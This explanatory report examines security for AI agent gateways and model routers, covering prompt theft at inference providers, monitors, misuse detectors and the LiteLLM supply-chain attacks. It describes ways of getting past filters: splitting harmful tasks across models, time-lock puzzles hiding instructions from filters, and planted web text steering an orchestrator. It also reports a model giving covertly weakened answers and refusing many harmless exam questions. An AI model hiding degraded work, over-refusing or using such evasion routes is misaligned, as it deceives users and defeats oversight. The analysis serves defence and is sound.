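The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing prompts from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

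The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a ZDR setting could not have helped, since it governs what the provider does with a request afterward. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered cheap access to models and kept logs of what customers sent. Dragos then saw people on what looked like home internet connections opening links and trying passwords from those requests by hand. The operator of one router was sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, but later told Dragos that this had stopped.

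The broadest pattern involved a Chinese AI lab. From July to October, its systems opened the links in over half of the prompts that Dragos addressed to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings evidently did not prevent it. This also happened when the prompts went to American providers that resold the lab's models. Dragos did not name the lab in its post, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified it as MiniMax.

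Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the problem also appeared at one large American provider, which fetched a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### What the providers admitted

Cornelißen summarizes the accounts that three providers published of their own incidents. Dragos has not named the three providers it found to be breached, so these three may or may not be the same ones.

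At Together AI, an AI coding agent published a credential by mistake while working on public code. Someone used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, and searched them for more credentials. Stricter retention rules would have helped by leaving fewer prompts to download. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

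In Phala's incident, by contrast, an attacker took over a server that was handling live requests without its full security protections, and could read prompts during processing. The affected requests came through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. Deleting the prompts after processing would not have protected them.

Novita said a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them. This is the closest parallel to a BGP route leak, because a working route carried requests to a company that should not have received them. Networks downstream of a route leak can see the extra network in the AS path, but a customer who receives a model's answer gets no comparable record of which companies handled the prompt.

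This is the main obstacle to an ASPA for model requests. A provider could sign a list of the companies to which it may forward prompts, and a router could refuse providers without one. But the router would still have no record of where a prompt went to compare with the list, because a provider that secretly forwards a prompt can return the answer as its own. That record has to come from tests like Dragos's.

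### Removing providers, and what audits miss

OpenRouter responded on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Researchers had flagged some of the providers involved, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

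The company is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use, checking network paths for signs of forwarding to third parties, and requiring validation before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status. Before these changes, a ZDR label was evidently not a reliable sign that a provider followed the policy.

According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax has disabled the system on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opening of links.

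This explanation accounts for many of the automatic visits. It may also fit the delays in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), which reports that test links opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests, since the system stored the links first.

One case is harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt to the Chinese lab, someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and KBY Technologies infers from this that whoever shared it had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough. If the lab was MiniMax, its employees might have found the link in the security logs, so the incident does not prove that MiniMax kept whole prompts. But a private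 link can itself be confidential, and storing one from a ZDR request is hard to reconcile with the promise not to retain data.

One encouraging sign for enforcement in this episode is that OpenRouter could cut off a provider within days, because it decides where its customers' requests go. It did not need other routers to agree, whereas a network operator that wants another network removed from the internet often needs the agreement of other operators.

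OpenRouter's power is limited, though. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, so other routers and their customers could not use its findings to protect themselves. A provider removed from OpenRouter can still sell through other routers. It may even keep receiving requests from OpenRouter's customers if a remaining provider forwards them, as happened when American companies resold the Chinese lab's models.

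Bait also detects only readers who use it. If a thief tries each stolen secret with a probability of 1%, and 200 of them are bait, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

With 20 pieces of bait, the chance falls to about 18%, so a single company running a small test could easily miss the thief. A reader who collects prompts for their content and never touches the links or passwords won't set off an alarm, however many prompts the testers send. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a provider is keeping its promises. The method also cannot show whether a provider substituted a cheaper model or altered an answer.

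Customers can reduce the number of unknown companies involved by choosing providers themselves or by buying directly from the company that runs the model. Dragos considers buying directly the option with the least exposure, short of customers running the model themselves. OpenRouter's customers can also restrict a request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, although anoni.net notes that the default setting allows providers that may store data. None of these measures protects a prompt from an attacker inside the chosen provider.

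Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and revoke it. Revoking works for a password or a key, but the company in the Lisbon example could not revoke a client's name. Its best protection is to have the gateway remove the name before the request leaves.

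## Judging what a request is for and where to send it

To remove the client's name from the hotel booking, the gateway has to determine that the hotel doesn't need it. A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because the hotel agent is allowed to use the booking tool and the name is the only improper detail in the call. Fixed rules can handle other requests, but this decision depends on what the information is for.

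### Rules that a program can apply exactly

The simplest useful rule compares what an action requires with what the agent may do. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, write it in set notation. Each agent i holds a set of capabilities Kᵢ, which can specify services, addresses, ranges of values and rate limits. If cap(a) is the set of capabilities that action a requires, the rule is:

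Allow(a, i) = 1 ⟺ cap(a) ⊆ Kᵢ

The gateway permits an action only if the agent holds every capability the action needs. Suppose the hotel agent may search for rooms and book one for up to 400 euros. The gateway permits a booking for 310 euros. If ordering transport is a separate capability, the gateway refuses the same booking with an airport transfer included, because the agent lacks that capability.

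Planted text may change which action the agent proposes, but it cannot change Kᵢ, so a manipulated agent can do only as much damage as the actions in that set allow. A smaller set means less possible damage. Paduraru and colleagues describe a method and ways to measure it, but report no experimental results.

Applying the rule still requires working out cap(a). This is easy for an MCP call, where the tool's name and the values have fixed places. But an A2A message might ask the hotel chain's agent to "look after anything the guest needs", and no program can turn that into a definite list of capabilities. A company could limit its agents to structured requests when they contact outsiders, but it would lose some of A2A's flexibility.

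Paduraru and colleagues add a trust score between 0 and 1 that summarizes how well an agent has recently followed the rules. If the score falls too low, the system can shrink the agent's capability set or send its work to a verifier. They present the score as a practical aid, not a security guarantee, which seems right because an agent that has behaved well for a month could still break the rules on its next call.

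### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Rules can also cover sequences of actions. One of Paduraru and colleagues' templates requires a verification step shortly before any call that has outside effects. Schneider worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor observes the steps of a single run and stops it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors like Anderson's, and gateways that can only allow or refuse all work this way.

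Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it permits everything except sending. The monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file, and never has to infer the program's purpose.

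Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
- A run that has broken the policy cannot become acceptable later.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, meaning that some specified bad event, such as exceeding a spending limit, never happens. A policy must be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but there are some safety properties that no monitor can enforce.

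Policies about the flow of information fail the first condition. Suppose the agent must not reveal the client's identity to the hotel chain. It leaves out the client's name but books the hotel next door to the client's office. Whether this gives the client away depends on which hotel the agent would have booked for a different client, and that booking never happens. A monitor could enforce a stricter policy, such as "send nothing outside the company after reading the calendar", but then the agent could not book a hotel. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow always enforce a stricter policy like this.

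A promise that every request will eventually get an answer fails the third condition, because the answer could still arrive however long the employee has waited. A 60-second deadline makes a violation observable, although stopping the run would not produce the missing answer. A gateway that can hold an action and release it later is somewhat more powerful than Schneider's monitor. It can delay a payment until the hotel confirms the room, for example, but it still cannot observe the bookings the agent would have made in other circumstances.

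### Deciding who may learn what

The client's name should not go to the hotel chain, but the company's accounting system may need it to charge the trip to the right project. To handle such cases, Tran and colleagues use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. The theory holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting, so medical details that are appropriate in a health app are not appropriate in a restaurant booking. A norm specifies the sender's role, the recipient's role, whom the information is about, its type and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

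Tran and colleagues would turn these norms into a check that the gateway runs whenever one party passes information to another. The check takes the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels as inputs. For the Lisbon trip, it might give these results.

| Information | Recipient | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's name and dates | Hotel chain | Book a room | Allow |
| Client's name | Hotel chain | Book a room | Redact |
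| Client's name | Accounting system | Charge the trip to a project | Allow |
| Passport number | Airline | Book a flight | Allow |
| Passport number | Restaurant | Reserve a table | Deny |

A filter that simply searched for the client's name would get one of those two cases wrong.

Once the gateway has the labels and the task, the check is as mechanical as the capability rule. Some earlier systems asked a model to apply the norms during the task, so the outcome was probabilistic. Fixed norms still require judgment before the check, because something has to label the calendar entry as confidential and identify the task. Tran and colleagues concede that an agent may supply misleading context, and fixed norms don't remove that weakness. For example, if the agent labels the client's name as the company to invoice, the check may allow the name to be sent to the hotel chain.

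In this design, each agent also declares its own role and trust level when it starts, and the control plane uses that declaration to set the agent's capabilities. This repeats the weakness of basic BGP, where networks accepted what others claimed about themselves. A company could reduce the problem by assigning roles itself and taking labels from the calendar system and the task from the orchestrator, so that the agent controls none of them. These measures would not catch a request to the hotel next door to the client's office, because a hotel's own address is ordinary information to send to that hotel.

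### Ten harmful calls in a million

When no rule covers a request, companies use detectors, usually language models or smaller classifiers, to estimate whether it is harmful. If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make one million calls, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 10 harmful calls and 1,000 harmless ones.

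True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 10 of the 1,010 alarms, or 1%, are real. If 1,000 of the million calls were harmful, the same detector would produce about 990 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real. A buyer therefore cannot work out from a vendor's accuracy figures how many alarms to believe without a rough idea of how common harmful calls are in its own traffic.

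Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing the 1,010 alarms takes about 84 hours, which may be worthwhile if the harmful calls are large fraudulent payments. Automatic refusal would interrupt 1,000 legitimate tasks, and some of the agents would look for another route. A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 10 true alarms and one false alarm, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two language models will probably flag many of the same harmless requests, so the real improvement would be smaller.

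*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a detector that Anthropic uses. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

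In the example above, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms for eight or nine real ones, far too many for automatic refusal, but the priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases. The comparison was with another classifier, not confirmed cases of misuse, so the figures would not include harm that both systems missed. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Self-assessment runs after the response, so it cannot stop that response, but it may prevent the next one.

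### Harmless parts of a harmful task

A detector that judges calls one at a time can be right about each of them and still miss harm that the calls cause together. Suppose five executives ask for trips to the same small town on the same day. Each booking is proper, but a travel company that receives all five might guess that a merger is under way.

People can also deliberately split a harmful task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this using models that are now long out of date. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less. In 300 tests that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while each alone succeeded about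 3% of the time or less. The gain varied between pairs. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

One model wrote the test questions and another graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. The more important result is that the capable model never had to produce anything harmful, so even a perfect filter on its traffic would have found nothing to block. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports a similar effect from splitting questions into parts, modest in cybersecurity and larger in biology.

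An orchestrator that divided the task can compare the steps' combined effect with what the employee asked for. Paduraru and colleagues support this with rules that apply to the record of a whole run, and their system identifies the first step that breaks a rule.

The orchestrator cannot do this if someone splits the task and submits the parts in separate sessions, through separate accounts or to separate companies. The weaker models that Jones and colleagues used were open models that people can run on their own machines, so part of the task may never pass through any company's routing layer. Delegating to an outside agent also hides part of the task. In the merger example, the orchestrator may handle all five trips but treat each as a separate task. Internet routing has no close equivalent, because a false route is false whatever else the network announces.

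Detecting a task split across requests requires records of more than one request. Zhang and colleagues' method covers a whole conversation. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. This conflicts with the zero-data-retention promises that customers rely on to limit leaks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its private questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since introduced safeguards for businesses that, the company says, match the protection of zero data retention and still let it police misuse.

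### The limits of a weaker filter

Better training cannot make prompt filters work for every possible model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this under cryptographic assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model they guard and have no access to its internals when in use, even if their developers can query the model during training. Many gateway filters fit this description, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones.

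The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a number r. The solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone without the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut. In the proof, the solution unlocks a harmful instruction hidden in an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter runs too briefly to do so.

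Other theorems in the paper cover models that cooperate with an attacker through a shared secret or a public key. Even a filter with far more computing time fails against these models. For some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter that checks the model's answers can separate harmful ones from harmless ones, even if it runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, assuming that certain hidden watermarks can survive the rewriting.

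The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The shared-secret theorem needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the public-key theorem needs secure public-key encryption. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A large quantum computer would break the classic time-lock puzzle, but researchers have built others from lattice problems, which may resist one. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly refuted the assumptions. A flaw in one encryption scheme would not refute them, because another scheme could take its place.

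It is harder to tell how much the theorems matter in practice. They show that unfilterable models exist, but not that any model in use is unfilterable, and Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct are contrived. Their proofs therefore don't fully support their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety. The proofs rule out a general guarantee, but a filter may still catch most of the harmful requests that people send to an ordinary model.

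The capability rule also still works. If an agent decodes a hidden instruction to make a payment, the gateway can refuse the payment without understanding the prompt. The rule doesn't help when the agent is permitted to take the harmful action. Self-assessment avoids the gap in computing power because the model judges its own conversation, but the judgment is worthless if the model is cooperating with the attacker. Ball and colleagues raise the same problem for any filter as capable as the model, since someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

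### Sending risky requests to a different model

When a model router's judgment about a request is uncertain, it can send the request to a different model. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then still gets an answer, so the operator can use a more sensitive detector. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, but OpenAI sends sensitive conversations to a model that reasons more carefully, while Anthropic sends risky requests to a less capable one.

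OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon route some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models, which take longer to reason before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI began testing the routing in late September, after some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

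The trigger had become broader by then. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switched models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided message by message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, and The Decoder notes that the switch was obvious only to users who did. Turley acknowledged "strong reactions" from users, and Bellan describes the response as mixed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the default model's answers, not how often the router misjudges a conversation.

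Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detected such a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

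Most of these fallbacks were probably false alarms. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a million sessions would contain 100 harmful ones, while a 5% fallback rate would produce 50,000 fallbacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

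Harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart in biology. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 initially sent almost all biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests but does not report how often the classifier misses them.

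At launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful cybersecurity requests. Each request was a single message, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles tasks split into parts.

The loudest objections concerned a restriction that users could not detect. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for such research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic apologized the next day. It promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Hiding a restriction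 also hurts the operator, because users who don't know that a rule has affected them can't report when it was applied wrongly.

Outside evaluations of Fable 5 provide some evidence of how reliable its routing was at launch. Artificial Analysis, which tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of its tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Since these were exam questions, most of the interventions were presumably false alarms. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%. All of these results predate the August changes, and none of the tests measured how many harmful requests got through. The rates vary so much by subject that a company would have to test a router on its own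 traffic.

Automatic switching applies to Anthropic's own apps, where users can turn it off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's message is harmless. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get no automatic switch. They receive a response with a reason for stopping and can configure a fallback.

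When an agent reaches Claude through a separate model router, the router's operator can therefore strongly influence what a refusal achieves. If the router treats the refusal as an outage and tries another company's model, only that model's safeguards apply. Customers may prefer this. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

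## When the checkpoint itself fails or is attacked

Access rules, detectors and model routers all run on software that can break or that an attacker can take over. A gateway is an especially attractive target because it concentrates secrets and traffic that would otherwise be spread over many agents and tools. It holds credentials to attach to approved calls, and it reads messages to find a client's name in them. Because it can refuse any call, anyone who controls or crashes it can also stop a company's agents from working.

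RPKI has only the last of these powers. It does not inspect internet traffic, but its records can make addresses unreachable. An intruder first used them to do this in 2024.

### How an intruder cut off Orange España

On 3 January 2024, someone logged in to the RIPE NCC account of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator. The account's weak password had appeared in a public leak, and anyone who logged in could publish ROAs for Orange's addresses. Madory's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* reconstructs the attack from archived RPKI records.

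The account had never published a ROA, so ROV classed much of Orange's address space as "not found" and other networks accepted its routes. The intruder began with small changes at 09:28 UTC, then in the early afternoon published ROAs for two /12 blocks, each with about a million addresses, that named an unrelated network as the origin. These ROAs covered more than a thousand of Orange's routes but matched none of them, so the routes became invalid. Large carriers rejected the invalid routes, and the number of Orange routes in the global table fell from about 9,200 to 7,400.

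*Signed but not secure* (benjojo, 2024) reports that most of Orange's roughly nine million customers lost access to many websites for three to four hours. The routes disappeared in stages because each network refreshes its RPKI data on its own schedule. Even at the worst point, nearly a third of the networks benjojo could observe still had a path to Orange, some of them because they did not use ROV.

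*Routing Security Landscape* (Madory, 2025) calls this the first use of ROV to deny service. The cryptography worked and routers applied the rule correctly. Madory argues that RPKI didn't cause the outage, just as a router wouldn't cause one if an intruder logged in and switched off its connections. That seems fair as a judgment of blame, but the wide adoption of ROV made the stolen password more dangerous, because far fewer networks would have acted on the false ROAs a few years earlier.

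RIPE NCC (2024) later found that data breaches had exposed the passwords of 870 accounts. It had not required a second login step before the attack, but now requires one for every account.

### What an authority could do to a network

The intruder in Spain posed as the address holder. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) considers what could happen if the authority above the holder made a mistake, was hacked or acted under government pressure. It compares the authority to a landlord who can evict a tenant without going to court.

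An authority can revoke a network's certificate, which puts it on a public list. It can also delete a record or replace it with one that covers fewer addresses, which is harder to notice. In one of the paper's examples, the carrier Sprint wants to disable one ROA that its customer Continental Broadband issued. Revoking the customer's certificate would disable four other ROAs, and the customers affected would probably complain. Sprint could instead issue a new certificate that leaves out 256 of the addresses. Only the targeted ROA needs those addresses, so the others remain valid.

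The effect on traffic depends on what other ROAs exist. Suppose AS64501 holds 203.0.112.0/22 and lets its customer, AS64500, announce 203.0.113.0/24. If the customer's ROA disappears and no other ROA covers the route, the route becomes "not found" and other networks still accept it. But if AS64501 has also published a ROA for its whole /22, that ROA covers the customer's route without matching it, so the route becomes invalid.

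This power also crosses borders, since the North American registry could act through Sprint's certificate to disable ROAs for networks in Europe and the Middle East, which would have little legal recourse. When Cooper and colleagues wrote, RPKI contained at most about 1,400 ROAs, so few networks depended on it. They showed what an authority could do without showing that any had done it. Goldberg and Forrest make the wider point in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure* (2014) that a hierarchy built for security also gives its authorities a way to enforce unrelated policies.

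A company's gateway has a similar hierarchy. Whoever controls the central rules can revoke one agent's permissions while all the others keep working.

### Missing records and wrong records

RPKI has coped much better with missing records than with wrong ones. ROAs covered 98.5% of Taiwan's addresses, one of the highest rates in the world, when an outage of several hours let them all expire. Madory found no disruption to traffic, because networks normally accept routes without a ROA, though ROV no longer protects those routes.

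Such a failure may go unnoticed for days. In January 2022, a growing log filled a disk at Japan's registry, which then could not renew its records. Routes covered by its ROAs became "not found" for about a week, until a user reported the problem, according to JPNIC's *Service outage* (2022). RIPE NCC's *Empty RPKI repositories (and missing trust anchor certificate) published* (2026) describes a larger failure on 7 January 2026, when a software update emptied the registry's repositories for nine minutes.

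A wrong record can be worse than none, even without an attacker. Madory's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* reports that North Korea's first ROA, created in March 2025, allowed blocks no smaller than a /22. The country was announcing four /24s, so all four became invalid.

*RPKI* (2024), a study of the system's maturity, describes current deployments as operating in "fail-open test mode". This is accurate when a record is missing, but a wrong record makes the system fail closed, as it did for Orange's customers.

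### Two compromises of one gateway

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects programs to models from many companies, either as a code library or as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, where they were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware was designed to collect cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and other secrets from any machine that ran it.

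According to FutureSearch, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 46 minutes and were downloaded 46,996 times. The number of affected companies is probably much lower, since automated systems can download the same package many times. Some companies may have been using LiteLLM without knowing it, through other packages that depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

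PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a credential exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. The attackers therefore got in through a tool meant to protect LiteLLM. Customers who ran the official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its components.

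LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing its container images. On 21 October, attackers compromised the new system too. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, and this time the public container images were also infected. The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the images stayed up for about an hour longer, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. The malware also took the keys for model providers from the gateway's database. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, notes that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the malicious version.

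*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key that ended up in a public code repository in May and led to the theft of three access tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious release. Requiring a second person's approval does not protect against an attacker who can act as both people.

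The October case also shows a weakness in signed updates. Signing could have protected Virtualizor's users from a false route. But LiteLLM's signature was genuine and showed only that the official pipeline had produced the software, so checking it would have made a customer more confident about installing the malware.

A gateway can also expose secrets without an attack. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw involving guardrails, the checks that customers add to inspect requests. If a custom guardrail returned the full request, the gateway could write the caller's API key into its logs in plain text. Administrators with access to spending records and anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the key. The flaw did not interrupt any requests, and LiteLLM lists its duration as unknown.

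### When the orchestrator is the weak point

If the orchestrator is a language model, attackers may be able to manipulate it with planted text instead of altering its software. This is more serious than manipulating a single agent, because the orchestrator reads the results of every step and directs the other agents. In the Lisbon example, the hotel agent might return a web page with planted text. That text could lead the orchestrator to ask the calendar agent for details of the client meeting and then tell the hotel agent to include them in a message to the hotel. Neither agent would exceed its permissions, because the calendar agent is allowed to read the calendar and the hotel agent is allowed to write to hotels. The two agents also may not have seen the planted text that led to the request.

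A separate gateway could still remove the client's name if it got the task and the data's labels from somewhere other than the orchestrator. This is a reason not to let one model both plan the work and decide whether it is allowed. *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026), by the gateway vendor Traefik, also argues for checks outside the agent, but its example is the March LiteLLM attack, in which one of the infected files was the gateway's own server program. Moving the check out of the agent protects it from the agent but not from an attack on the gateway.

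### Failing open and failing closed

A gateway needs a rule for what to do when it cannot complete a check. Suppose the software that applies the rules stops responding at 10:00, and the hotel agent sends a booking a minute later. A gateway that fails open lets the call through, and one that fails closed refuses it.

A gateway that fails open would behave as follows:

1. It waits for a decision until a time limit expires.
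2. It forwards the booking and, if it is well designed, marks the log entry as unchecked.
3. Other agents also carry on working, so staff may not notice the failure for some time.
4. An attacker who can keep the check from responding can get any call through.

A gateway that fails closed would produce a different result:

1. It waits for a decision until the time limit expires.
2. It refuses the booking and returns an error.
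3. Every other agent that needs the gateway also stops, so staff notice quickly.
4. Agents look for other ways to finish their tasks, and an employee with urgent work may give one of them a direct key. If nobody removes the key afterward, the agent can continue to avoid the gateway.

Ordinary faults can cause such a stoppage. In April 2026, LiteLLM gateways froze for 30 to 120 seconds when their database stopped responding, and their hosting systems shut them down. In February, an outdated list made the gateway refuse valid requests for newly added Anthropic models for about three hours.

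Cooper and colleagues describe the same choice for routers. A router that drops invalid routes is protected from hijacks but can lose access to a legitimate destination if RPKI is wrong. A router that merely prefers valid routes can still reach that destination, but it will also follow a false route for a smaller block of addresses, because no valid route for that exact block competes with it.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that an unchecked call is harmful, H the cost if a harmful call succeeds, and D the cost of refusing a harmless one. Failing open has the lower expected cost when:

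p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful. If a harmful calendar lookup costs 5 euros and refusing a harmless one costs 1 euro of an employee's time, failing open costs half a cent per call on average, and failing closed costs almost 1 euro. If the call instead pays a 2,000-euro invoice and a delay costs 50 cents, failing open costs 2 euros on average, and failing closed costs about 50 cents.

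These results assume that harmful calls are as rare during an outage as at other times. An attacker who disables the check will send harmful calls while it is down. If half the calendar lookups are harmful during the outage, failing open costs 2.50 euros per lookup, while failing closed costs 50 cents. A company therefore cannot choose its default from its normal error rate alone.

A gateway can sometimes avoid the choice by using its last known rules for a limited time. Some older versions of validators did this in January 2025, when a file from ARIN, the North American registry, grew too large for them. In the mailing-list thread *ARIN RPKI Trust Anchor Issue* (Gorman, 2025), Snijders explains that these validators kept using the previous file for about 40 hours, until it expired. This gave operators time to fix the problem, but apparently nobody noticed it before then. The sidecars that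 Tran and colleagues propose could also keep applying stored rules if the control plane failed, but they would not be updated during that time if an agent lost a permission.

The right default depends on the action:

| Action | If the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar | Use the last known rules for a short time, then allow only routine lookups | A wrong lookup usually does little harm if the information stays inside the company |
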